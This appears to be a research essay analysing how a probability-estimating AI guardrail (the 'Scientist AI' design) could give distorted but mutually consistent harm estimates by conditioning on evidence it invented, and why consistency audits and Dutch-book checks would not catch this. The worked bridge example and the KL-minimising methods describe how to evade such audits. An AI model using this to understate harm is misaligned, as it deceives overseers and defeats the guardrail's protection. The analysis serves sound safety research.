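# Conditioning on invented evidence: how a predictor could give coherent but distorted answers

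## What does it mean to condition on evidence that does not exist?

A predictor is a system that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. For example, given a bridge's maintenance records, it might return a 30% chance that the bridge has a serious defect. Conditioning means updating a probability to account for an observation. A predictor conditions on invented evidence when it updates on an observation that nobody made. Its answers are distorted, but they agree with one another because they all come from the same calculation.

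The possibility matters to a family of proposals for safe AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the estimate is high. The guardrail therefore depends on honest estimates. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce, by accident, a predictor that understates harm in the coordinated way a catastrophe would require. They also expect a misleading explanation to break the consistency rules that tie probabilities together, and expect the training objective to penalise this. In a non-technical account of the same design,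 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, expect explicit causal reasoning to make goals "harder to hide". Invented evidence might let a predictor with hidden goals stay consistent, despite the hope these arguments offer that it would eventually contradict itself.

### Worlds, odds and coherence

Probability theory starts from a list of possible worlds, exactly one of which is actual. A probability distribution gives each world a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

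Let A be the claim that a bridge has a serious defect, and B the claim that a scan of it shows an anomaly. Given the evidence the predictor really has, A has a probability of 30%. The scan shows an anomaly 90% of the time if there is a defect and 10% of the time if there is not. Each claim can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. A defect with an anomaly has weight 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and a defect that the scan misses has 0.03. A sound bridge with an anomaly has 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and a sound bridge with a clean scan has the remaining 0.63. The probability of an anomaly is 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%. The four weights make up the honest distribution, P, which is the distribution that the predictor's model of the world supports given the evidence it really has.

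Now suppose somebody runs the scan and it shows an anomaly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks conditioning into three steps: zeroing, rescaling and resetting. Zeroing removes all weight from the worlds that the observation rules out, here the two with a clean scan. Rescaling multiplies the surviving weights by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again, which keeps the ratios between them the same. The surviving weights are 0.27 and 0.07, and dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives about 0.79 and 0.21. Resetting recalculates the probability of every claim by adding up the new weights of the worlds in which it is true. Only the world with weight 0.79 contains a defect, so the probability of a defect has risen from 30% to 79%. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where the bar reads "given".

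The same step is easier to follow in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false; for the anomaly that is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that joins them:

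new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For the scan, the odds are 3/7 × 9 = 27/7, which is 79% again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the "weight of evidence". *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014) traces this idea to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, with Alan Turing and I. J. Good among those who later found it independently. Several weights can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once one knows whether the claim is true.

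A set of probabilities is coherent if one distribution could have produced them all. Philosophers often use bets to show the harm of incoherence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, a person assigns 75% to a claim and 30% to its negation. She will therefore pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

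A crude distortion of the bridge figures would produce this kind of incoherence. Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance of a defect instead of 30%, but doesn't change its other answers. An auditor (anyone who checks a predictor by questioning it) asks how likely an anomaly is, and gets 90% if there is a defect, 10% if there is none, and 34% overall. But if the chance of a defect is 2%, the overall figure must be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10, which is 11.6%. The auditor can therefore detect the distortion from these four answers.

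Patching the scan answer as well would only shift the problem to other answers, because a predictor answers many questions, such as what repairs will cost, whether traffic will be restricted next year, and whether the engineers will order new steel. Each answer depends on the defect to some degree and would need its own correction. Keeping these corrections consistent would be even harder under the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. Bengio and colleagues want every query to go to a fresh instance of the system, with no memory of earlier queries, so that the answer depends only on the present query. Such a predictor cannot look up its earlier answers and match them.

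### A second inspection that never took place

A predictor can condition on evidence that does not exist. Let E be the claim that a second inspection has passed the bridge, when no second inspection took place. The predictor can still work out what a pass would imply, because it knows that a bridge with a serious defect would pass with probability 4% and a bridge without one with probability 84%. The likelihood ratio is 0.04 / 0.84, or 1/21. The odds of a serious defect therefore fall from 3/7 to 3/7 × 1/21 = 1/49, which is a probability of exactly 2%.

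The predictor gets the other answers by applying the same operation to every world. We assume in the table that once we know whether the bridge is defective, learning whether it passed the inspection doesn't change what we expect the scan to show.

| World | Honest weight (P) | Weight in which E is also true | After rescaling (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, anomaly | 0.27 | 0.0108 | 0.018 |
| Defect, clean scan | 0.03 | 0.0012 | 0.002 |
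| No defect, anomaly | 0.07 | 0.0588 | 0.098 |
| No defect, clean scan | 0.63 | 0.5292 | 0.882 |
| Total | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

The last column is the distorted distribution, Q, from which the predictor now answers. It puts the probability of a defect at 0.018 + 0.002 = 2% and of an anomaly at 0.018 + 0.098 = 11.6%. The crude distortion failed on this second figure. Here, nobody had to work out an answer about the scan to match the one about the defect, because both come from Q. The same holds for any further question, since conditioning on a possible event always yields another probability distribution. The predictor doesn't need to remember its earlier answers, as long as it conditions on the same E for every question.

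Much of what the predictor returns is still true. It still gives a 90% chance of an anomaly if there is a defect and a 10% chance if there is none (0.018 / 0.020 and 0.098 / 0.980 in the table). An engineer who tested how it relates scans to defects would find no error. The only distortion is in how much weight it gives to worlds with a defect relative to worlds without one.

E is also plausible. The third column adds up to 0.60, which is the correct probability that a second inspection, had there been one, would have passed the bridge. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues are concerned about conditions with probability zero. For those, the formula divides zero by zero, so any answer satisfies it, and a hidden process could use that freedom to steer. They would therefore have a guardrail reject questions that contain impossible or contradictory assumptions. Because E has a probability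 of 60%, the probability of a defect given E has only one correct value, 2%. The predictor returns that value in answer to a question that did not mention E.

So the arithmetic is correct, and the mistake is using it in this situation. As a rule for updating beliefs, conditioning applies to someone who has just learned E and nothing else, but the formula has no term for whether that happened.

### Named evidence and soft evidence

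Any observation with a likelihood ratio of 1/21 would meet the target of 2%, so the story could have been different. For instance, a stricter inspection might pass 2% of defective bridges and 42% of sound ones. The honest probability of a pass would then be 30% instead of 60%, but the probability of a defect given a pass would still be 2%. Only the ratio matters for this purpose, which suggests leaving the story out.

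Soft evidence consists only of a likelihood ratio. For example, the predictor multiplies the odds of a defect by 1/21 without supposing that any particular thing occurred. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in the 1980s as "virtual evidence", for cases in which an observation is real but hard to put into words or to trust fully. He added a dummy node to the model, attached it to the claim in question, and treated it as observed. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) describes this as conditioning on an unspecified "virtual proposition".

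The literature does not agree on these terms. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) reserves "soft evidence" for a different case, in which somebody states a claim's new probability outright and the model adjusts to it. This adjustment is called Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It sets the claim to its new probability and leaves unchanged every probability conditional on the claim or on its negation. According to *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022), Jeffrey's method starts from how probable the claim is once the evidence is in, whereas Pearl's starts from how probable the evidence is if the claim is true.

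Confusing them can change the answer substantially. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) works through a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it 90% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of healthy people. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. If 80% is the new probability of a positive result, the chance of disease is about 12%. If 80% is only the strength of the evidence, to be weighed against how rare positive results are, the chance is about 3%. In the bridge example, a predictor that sets the probability of the defect to 2% by Jeffrey's rule gets exactly the last column of the table, just as it does with a ratio of 1/21. If it treated 2% and 98% as likelihoods instead, it would lower the probability too far, to about 0.9%.

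The named inspection and the soft ratio give identical answers in the table, but they give different answers to broader questions. If a second inspection passed the bridge, somebody carried it out on some date and probably sent a bill. A predictor that conditions consistently on the named inspection must raise the probability of all this, and an auditor can look for the bill. Soft evidence changes other answers only as far as they depend on the defect. The Scientist AI design includes a component that proposes explanations in ordinary language for the predictor to evaluate. The second inspection could appear in one of these explanations, where a reader might find it persuasive or might check it. With only a factor of 1/21, the reader would have no reason to accept the answer and no event to check.

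### Mistakes, suppositions and poisoned data

A predictor can give a wrong answer of 2% for other reasons, and a single answer is not enough to tell which applies. The predictor might be mistaken, for example. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it is calibrated and non-strategic, but an honest predictor may still have thin data, poor starting assumptions or too little computing power. Its report then matches its model, but the model is wrong. With the invented inspection, the predictor reports 2% even though its model supports 30%.

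The 2026 argument sets "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" aside as a separate problem, but honest mistakes can also be coordinated. If a clerk files another bridge's pass certificate under this one, and the predictor has no reason to doubt the filing, it will return much the same figures as a predictor that invented the inspection, and they will fit together just as well. The two cases differ in whether the system has a record that supports the answer, which coherence alone cannot show.

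A user may also ask for the calculation directly. The correct answer to "Suppose a second inspection passed the bridge; how likely is a defect?" is 2%, and any competent predictor should be able to give it. The Scientist AI proposals depend on such questions. To keep a forecast from influencing the event it forecasts, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the system's output had no effect on the world, and notes that such questions "need not reflect how the world actually is". In those cases, the question states the condition openly. The invented inspection is added after the user has asked a question without any such condition, and the user takes the reply as a statement about the real bridge. It is awkward to rule this out by limiting what the system can do, because answering hypothetical questions well is part of its job.

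Poisoned data are a different problem. If someone outside the system plants a forged inspection report in the records, a predictor that takes the report at face value arrives at 2% from evidence it really received. The Scientist AI design defends against this by recording most sources in its training data as claims that somebody made, so that the system has to infer whether the claims are true. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A system trained on records of who wrote what would learn about the people who write such things, without necessarily coming to agree with them. A forged report would likewise be recorded as "a document states that the bridge passed". The defence has limits, and the 2026 argument also requires that nobody has adversarially curated the observations. Neither precaution protects against an invented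 observation, because it never passes through the data.

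## Why do answers based on one invented observation agree with each other?

The answers based on the invented bridge inspection agreed with each other because of how conditioning is defined. The same holds for any number of claims and any observation that has nonzero probability under P.

### The proof

Let E be a claim with a probability above zero. The distorted distribution gives any claim y the probability

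Q(y) = P(y and E) / P(E)

A probability distribution has to satisfy three axioms, and Q satisfies them because P does:

- No probability is below zero. P(y and E) is at least zero and P(E) is above zero, so Q(y) is at least zero.
- A claim that cannot be false has a probability of 1. If y is such a claim, "y and E" is true in exactly the worlds where E is true, so Q(y) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.
- If y and z cannot both be true, the probability of "y or z" is the sum of their probabilities. The worlds where y and E are true do not overlap with the worlds where z and E are true, so P adds their weights, and dividing by P(E) preserves the sum.

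Most questions also come with a context, x, such as a scan result that the user supplies. Provided that x and E can both be true, conditioning Q on x gives

Q(y | x) = Q(x and y) / Q(x) = P(x and y and E) / P(x and E) = P(y | x, E)

because P(E) cancels. The right-hand side is what the predictor computes when it takes one question, with its context, and adds E. The left-hand side is what a user would work out from the predictor's other answers. For instance, suppose a user says that the scan has shown an anomaly and asks about a defect. The predictor's other answers imply 0.018 / 0.116, which is 15.5%. Starting afresh, the predictor takes the honest odds after an anomaly, 27/7, and multiplies them by 1/21. That gives 9/49, which is also 15.5%. The honest answer is 79%.

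The proof works only if the predictor uses the same E for every question. Suppose it used the invented inspection for the question about the defect, but weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, for the question about the scan. It would report a 2% chance of a defect but work out the scan as if that chance were 12.5%. It would then give a 20% chance of an anomaly, although its other answers imply 11.6%.

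If the predictor bases all its answers on the same invented observation E, comparing those answers with one another cannot reveal that E was invented, because an honest predictor that had really observed E would give the same answers.

### Bets that cannot lose

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence precisely in terms of betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti equated a person's degrees of belief with the prices at which they would bet, and in 1937 he called them "coherent" if they did not allow a Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem, somebody can construct a Dutch book from bets at any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability.

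In the crude distortion from the bridge example, the predictor puts the chance of a defect at 2% but leaves the chance of a scan anomaly at 90% with a defect, 10% without one, and 34% overall. At these figures, a bet that pays $100 if there is a defect and an anomaly costs $1.80, and one that pays $100 if there is an anomaly without a defect costs $9.80. An auditor buys both for $11.60 and sells the predictor a $100 bet on an anomaly for $34. If the scan shows an anomaly, the auditor collects $100 and pays out $100. If it doesn't, neither side pays anything more. Either way, the auditor keeps the $22.40 difference in price.

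The converse theorem matters more for an invented observation. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if the prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Their proofs restrict the permitted bets, for example to a finite number, but an auditor can only ask a finite number of questions. Since Q obeys the axioms, nobody can construct a Dutch book against it.

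A bettor with better information can still expect to profit. At the distorted price, a bet that pays $100 if there is a defect costs $2, although it is worth $30 by the honest distribution. The buyer gains $28 on average but loses $2 in the 70% of cases where the bridge is sound. Someone who has opened up the bridge and found the defect is certain to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this complication for the converse theorem: a person who gives a known truth a probability below 1 is open to a sure loss in one sense, even if her probabilities obey the axioms. One remedy is to count only losses that do not depend on contingent facts. Coherence in this restricted sense protects the predictor from a bettor who knows only its answers.

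Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the betting idea to measure inconsistency. They ran ten checks, including whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 and whether answers obey the law of total probability (the rule that gave 11.6% for the scan). The score on each check is the profit a bettor could guarantee in a simulated market that opens at the forecaster's prices and adjusts them as the bettor trades. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which corresponds to giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. The crude bridge answers score about 0.077 on the law of total probability. Answers taken exactly from Q score zero on all ten checks.

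The same researchers found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets, violations of the basic rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes (lower is better). They hoped that consistency could stand in for accuracy on questions that will not resolve for years. But they tested only a small set of language models from 2024, and part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both. Invented evidence would make a predictor less accurate without making it less consistent. If the right probability of a defect is 30%, a perfectly coherent predictor that reports 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.288. That is worse than the 0.21 expected from answering 30%, and also worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

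### Repairing one answer at a time

A predictor could instead try to correct the other answers individually, but the number of corrections grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no claims about the bridge, there are 20 single claims, 190 pairs that might both be true, and 2²⁰ − 1 combinations in all, or about a million. The predictor would need to correct the probability of each one that depends on the defect.

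Paleka and colleagues tried a version of this to make an honest but inconsistent forecaster more consistent. Their program takes a question, generates related questions, puts them all to the underlying model, and replaces the answers with the consistent set that a bettor would use to win the largest guaranteed profit. This repair would change all four of the crude bridge answers. The chance of a defect would rise from 2% to 3.4%, and the chance of an anomaly would fall from 34% to 20.6%. The two conditional answers, which were correct, would move from 90% to 94.7% and from 10% to 18%.

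One round of repair is often not enough, because each answer gets its own set of related questions. In an example from the paper, a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing neighbouring pairs gives about 55% and 65% for the question and its paraphrase, which still disagree. The program can repair these answers again, but the number of queries multiplies at each level. A check that involves four questions would need 256 queries per answer for four levels of repair. In trials with the small model GPT-4o mini, repairs improved consistency on the checks they targeted, but did not reliably improve it on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

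These trials involved outside corrections to a model that has no single underlying distribution. A predictor that calculates its answers from one distribution has no inconsistencies to correct, although conditioning on the invented observation may take more computation than answering honestly.

The predictor could also keep the 34% chance of an anomaly and remain coherent by reporting a 2% chance of a defect and raising the scan's false alarm rate from 10% to about 33%, since 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.329 is 34%. But it would then have to mislead users about how well the scanner works, which engineers may know from other bridges. If a set of such adjustments makes every answer agree, the answers again come from a single distribution, and we would need to check whether that distribution also amounts to conditioning on something invented.

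### Why every coherent distortion amounts to invented evidence

It does, under a mild condition. Suppose there is a number M such that Q never gives any world more than M times the weight that P gives it. Now construct a piece of evidence E by deciding how probable it is in each world w:

P(E | w) = Q(w) / (M × P(w))

The condition ensures that this figure lies between 0 and 1, so it is a legitimate probability. (In a world where P is zero, Q must be zero too, and any value will do.) The overall probability of E is the sum of P(w) × P(E | w) over all worlds. P(w) cancels, which leaves the sum of Q(w) / M, and since the weights of Q add up to 1, the result is 1/M. Conditioning on E then gives each world the weight

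P(w | E) = P(w) × P(E | w) / P(E) = (Q(w) / M) / (1/M) = Q(w)

which is the distorted distribution. The reverse also holds. If Q comes from conditioning on E, then Q(w) = P(w and E) / P(E), which cannot exceed P(w) / P(E), so M = 1/P(E) satisfies the condition.

For the distortion that alters the false alarm rate, the largest ratio of Q to P is 4.6, so the calculation looks like this:

| World | P | Q | Q / P | Probability of E in this world |
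|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, anomaly | 0.27 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Defect, clean scan | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| No defect, anomaly | 0.07 | 0.322 | 4.6 | 1 |
| No defect, clean scan | 0.63 | 0.658 | 1.044 | 0.227 |

The evidence has an overall probability of 1/4.6, or about 22%, and behaves like a report that the scanner gives false alarms on sound bridges. Q is the distribution that such a report would justify, although nobody had to think of the report to produce Q.

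Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved this theorem in 1982. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) extends it and explains why philosophers wanted it. People often change their minds because of an experience they can't express as a claim, such as a glimpse of a colour in a dim room. The theorem shows when such a change could, in principle, have come from learning a claim in a richer vocabulary than the person's own. If the list of worlds is finite, the only requirement is that no world goes from zero probability to a positive one. Most, but not all, distortions meet this requirement.

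The evidence need not be a claim that the predictor can be asked about. Huttegger describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an automaton's probabilities change in ways that its engineer cannot trace to any particular claim. The automaton might still be conditioning on something in its own language, which the engineer cannot read. The construction of E is also a general form of Pearl's virtual evidence, and the formula above gives the likelihoods for any Q that meets the condition.

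The theorem doesn't show how the predictor arrived at Q. It might produce the same answers because training gave it a distorted view of bridges, with no honest estimate of 30% stored anywhere. Huttegger treats a failure of the condition as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that no learning event supports the change. Meeting the condition shows only that some evidence could have supported it. So "conditioning on invented evidence" describes every distorted distribution that meets the condition, but it describes the predictor's mechanism only if the predictor also has an honest P and departs from it.

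### How improbable the evidence has to be

Since P(E) = 1/M, the most probable evidence that could produce Q has the smallest M that works. That M is the largest ratio of Q to P in any world. Lowering the chance of a defect from 30% to 2% raises the chance of a sound bridge from 70% to 98%. If the predictor raises the probability of every world with a sound bridge by the same factor, that factor is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4. The evidence can then have a probability of up to 1/1.4, or about 71%.

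Suppose the honest chance of a defect is 2% and the predictor reports 30%. Conditioning on the invented evidence must then multiply the probability of a defect by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, so the evidence can have a probability of at most 1/15, or about 7%.

Both changes need evidence of the same strength. The likelihood ratio is 1/21 for lowering the probability and 21 for raising it, so the weight of evidence is about 3.04 in natural logarithms either way. The changes differ in how often such evidence can occur. Most bridges in the example are sound, so an event that strongly suggests a sound bridge can happen most of the time. An event that would raise the chance of a defect from 2% to 30% cannot happen often, because then more than 2% of bridges would have defects.

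The same limits follow from a rule that Huttegger discusses as a general form of the "reflection principle": the probability before learning is a weighted average of the probabilities one might have afterwards. Let e be the probability of the evidence and r the chance of a defect if the evidence fails to appear. When the predictor lowers the probability,

0.30 = e × 0.02 + (1 − e) × r

Since r cannot exceed 1, e can't exceed 5/7. At that limit, a defect would be certain if the evidence failed to appear. When the predictor raises the probability,

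0.02 = e × 0.30 + (1 − e) × r

and since r cannot be below 0, e cannot exceed 1/15.

These figures are upper limits, because less probable evidence with the same likelihood ratio works equally well. The two versions of the invented inspection, with pass probabilities of 60% and 30%, are an example.

The asymmetry is unhelpful for a guardrail that has to warn of unlikely harm. The predictor could lower the chance of a defect from 30% to zero by inventing an event with a probability of 70%. If the honest chance is 2%, it could lower it to 0.1% with an event that has a probability of about 98%. Neither event would look far-fetched. Concealing many separate dangers requires much less likely evidence. For 50 unrelated bridges, each with a 30% chance of a defect, reporting 2% for each requires combined evidence with a probability of at most (5/7)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20 million. The answers would still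 be coherent, because conditioning works on any event with a probability above zero. But if the predictor had to name the evidence in an explanation, a reader would have good reason to doubt that evidence.

### Invented data in statistics

Statisticians have openly used invented data for decades, usually to specify a prior, which is a distribution that describes beliefs before the data arrive. I. J. Good proposed a "Device of Imaginary Results" in 1950. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes his example about extrasensory perception (ESP). Suppose someone guesses a run of random digits from 0 to 9 and gets every one right, as a person with ESP would. Each correct guess multiplies the odds of ESP by 10. Anyone who would believe in ESP after 20 correct guesses must already give it odds better than 1 to 10²⁰, and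 anyone who would still reject it after three must give it odds below 1 to 1,000. The imagined results only help people find out what they already believe, and nobody performs the experiment or adds its results to real data.

Other methods do add the invented observations to the calculation. An engineer who has found 3 defects among 10 similar bridges, and has no other opinion, would estimate a defect rate of 30%. Adding 140 imaginary sound bridges changes this to 3 in 150, or 2%. Invented counts like these are equivalent to a beta distribution, a common type of prior for an unknown rate. *Catalytic Priors* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a beta prior as adding a certain number of successes and failures to the real data, and traces related discussions to at least the 1960s. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) states the general result that in the exponential family,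 a large class of standard models, every "conjugate" prior (one that keeps its mathematical form after an update) is equivalent to the likelihood of some imaginary observations. It credits Good with the idea, although the calculation that Held and colleagues describe runs in the opposite direction, from imagined results back to the prior.

Econometricians use the same technique, which they call adding "dummy observations", to build in a view about how an economic model should behave when that view is hard to state as a distribution over the model's parameters. An early case may be Henri Theil's use of "mental observations" to help a regression distinguish variables that move closely together. Ridge regression, a routine method for keeping a model's coefficients small, is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of zero for each coefficient.

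Users of these methods declare the invented data and limit their influence. In a simulated drug trial with 60 patients per dose, Polson and Sokolov added 10 imaginary patients on placebo, one of whom responded, and 10 on the highest dose, three of whom responded. They based these rates on published trials of similar drugs. The average estimates moved by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the ranges of uncertainty became 3–6% narrower. Huang and colleagues generate their imaginary data from a simpler model and give them less weight "because they are not real". In their analysis of a job-training programme, 400 invented people had the combined weight of 24 real ones. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes using an AI model to generate the imaginary data, again with a setting that controls their influence. An advantage is that the analyst doesn't use the real data both to invent observations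 and to fit the model.

So imaginary observations inside a predictor are not evidence of dishonesty. Its honest distribution may well contain some, because they can express a genuine prior. In the dishonest case, the predictor starts with a conclusion and works backwards. Held and colleagues discuss a similar worry about "reverse-Bayes" methods, in which an analyst fixes the conclusion and calculates the prior that would lead to it from the data. Some statisticians object that this permits cheating, while others reply that it need not lead to cheating. An analyst can publish the calculated prior and let readers judge whether it is reasonable. A predictor that starts from 30%, fixes its answer at 2% and calculates that it needs a likelihood ratio of 1/21 does a closely related calculation, but it reports only the 2%.

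## Which false distribution departs least from the honest one?

Many false distributions put the chance of a defect at 2%. The invented inspection produces one of them, and the distortion that raised the scanner's false alarm rate is another. Statisticians commonly measure how far such a distribution departs from the original with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions Q and P over the same worlds, it is

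KL(Q ‖ P) = the sum, over all worlds w, of Q(w) × ln(Q(w) / P(w))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any world has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

With the invented inspection, the ratio of Q to P is 1/15 in both worlds with a defect and 1.4 in both worlds without one. The divergence is therefore 0.02 × ln(1/15) + 0.98 × ln 1.4 = 0.276 nats. The false alarm distortion has a divergence of 0.466 nats, so it departs further from P even though it gives the same 2% probability of a defect.

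*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszár, 1975) introduced the term "I-projection" for the member Q of a set of distributions that has the smallest divergence KL(Q ‖ P) from P. A convex set, which contains every mixture of any two of its members, has at most one I-projection. The distributions that give a defect a 2% chance form a convex set, because a mixture of two of them also gives it a 2% chance.

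### Moving the probability of one claim

Let p be the honest probability of a claim A, and q the probability that the predictor wants to report. The divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(Q ‖ P) = [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + q × (divergence within A) + (1 − q) × (divergence within not-A)

"Divergence within A" compares the probabilities that Q and P give conditional on A, and "divergence within not-A" compares those they give conditional on not-A. The choice of q fixes the part in square brackets. The other two parts cannot be negative, and they are both zero only if Q keeps all of P's probabilities conditional on A and on not-A. The I-projection therefore multiplies the weight of every world where A is true by q/p, and that of every other world by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

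This is Jeffrey's rule, also called Jeffrey conditioning. In the bridge example the two factors are 1/15 and 1.4, and dividing the first by the second gives 1/21, the likelihood ratio of the invented inspection. So the I-projection, Jeffrey conditioning and soft evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/21 all give the same distribution. They also agree when the predictor sets new probabilities for several claims, exactly one of which must be true. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe this as well known and cite Diaconis and Zabell.

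The false alarm distortion also changes what the scan is likely to show on a sound bridge. Its divergence within not-A is 0.194 nats, which contributes 0.98 × 0.194 = 0.190 nats, the whole gap between 0.276 and 0.466.

Which answers stay honest depends on which claim the predictor changes. Suppose it wants to lower the chance of a scan anomaly from 34% to 15%. The I-projection now preserves the probabilities conditional on the scan, so the chance of a defect is still 79% after an anomaly and 4.5% after a clean scan. The overall chance of a defect falls to 15.8%. But the scanner now appears to detect 76% of defects instead of 90%, and to give false alarms on 4% of sound bridges instead of 10%. An engineer who knows the scanner might notice. The predictor could keep the scanner's figures at their honest values and still reach 15% by lowering the chance of a defect to 6.25%, but this would be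 a larger departure from the honest distribution, 0.176 nats instead of 0.092.

The predictor might combine the two approaches, taking 15.8% as the chance of a defect while keeping the honest scanner figures. The chance of an anomaly would then be 22.6%, which is closer to the target but still above it. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) proves that using Jeffrey's rule in this way reduces the KL divergence between the target and the prediction. In the paper's example, one update reduces it only from about 1.336 to 1.087. Pearl's way of applying uncertain evidence doesn't guarantee any reduction.

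### Moving an average

A predictor may want to move an average instead of the probability of one claim. Suppose inspectors grade the cracks in a bridge from 0 (none) to 2 (severe), and the honest probabilities of the three grades are 70%, 20% and 10%. The average grade is 0.4, and the predictor wants to report an average of 0.1. Many distributions have this average. The I-projection is the one with the form

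Q(w) = P(w) × e^(λ f(w)) / Z

where f(w) is the grade in world w, λ is a number that sets how strong the shift is, and Z scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

To find λ, write t for e^λ. The weights before scaling are 0.7, 0.2t and 0.1t². Requiring an average of 0.1 gives

0.19t² + 0.18t − 0.07 = 0

and so t is about 0.296. The weights add up to 0.768, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of 91.1%, 7.7% and 1.1%. The chance of severe cracking has fallen from 10% to 1.1%.

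Conditioning on an invented observation would give this same distribution. The observation would be a pass from an inspection that passes every bridge with grade 0, 29.6% of those with grade 1, and 8.8% of those with grade 2, so each extra grade of cracking multiplies the chance of a pass by 0.296. Under the honest distribution, the chance of a pass would be 76.8%, which is the value of Z. Changing the probability of a single claim is the special case in which f is 1 in worlds where the claim is true and 0 elsewhere, and e^λ is then the likelihood ratio.

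### Why no other distribution comes closer

A short proof shows that the tilted distribution has the smallest divergence. Let R be any distribution with the required average, m. The logarithm of Q(w)/P(w) is λ f(w) − ln Z, so its average under R is λm − ln Z. This is the same for every such R, including Q itself, for which it equals KL(Q ‖ P). For each world, ln(R/P) is the sum of ln(R/Q) and ln(Q/P). Averaging over R gives

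KL(R ‖ P) = KL(R ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

Since KL(R ‖ Q) is positive unless R and Q are the same, every other distribution with the required average lies further from P.

Csiszár called this an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths. The paths from P to Q and from Q to R meet at the right angle, and the path from P to R is the hypotenuse. In the bridge example, the invented inspection is 0.276 nats from the honest distribution, and the false alarm distortion is 0.190 nats from the invented inspection. These add up to 0.466 nats, the divergence of the false alarm distortion from the honest distribution. The divergence of any false distribution that meets the target therefore has one part that is unavoidable and another that depends on how far the distribution is from the I-projection.

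The equation also lets a predictor add targets in stages. If it has already lowered the chance of a defect to 2% and must also meet a target for another answer, it can project from Q instead of starting again from P, as long as it keeps the first target.

The comparison with geometry has limits. KL divergence isn't a true distance, because KL(Q ‖ P) and KL(P ‖ Q) usually differ. For convex sets in general, the left side of the equation can be larger than the right. Csiszár found that the two sides are equal when the targets are on averages and the list of worlds is finite, but he constructed an exception with infinitely many worlds and targets.

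### The direction of the divergence matters

Log loss, a common way to score forecasters, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives 2% to a defect loses 3.91 if there is one and 0.02 if there is not. If the honest 30% is right, the expected loss is 1.188 for reporting 2% and 0.611 for reporting 30%. The difference, 0.577 nats, is KL(P ‖ Q).

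KL(P ‖ Q) is the reverse of KL(Q ‖ P), the divergence that the I-projection minimises. KL(Q ‖ P) averages over the false distribution, while KL(P ‖ Q) averages over the honest one, which here represents how often things really happen. If a predictor reports 2% when the honest probability is 30%, KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.276 nats and KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.577 nats. Csiszár mentioned that Čencov had developed a similar geometry with the order reversed.

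For a single claim, the same false distribution minimises both measures. KL(P ‖ Q) also splits into a fixed part, a part within A and a part within not-A, and the last two are again zero if Q keeps the honest conditional probabilities. A predictor that must report 2% would therefore use Jeffrey conditioning whether it minimised KL(Q ‖ P) or its expected log loss.

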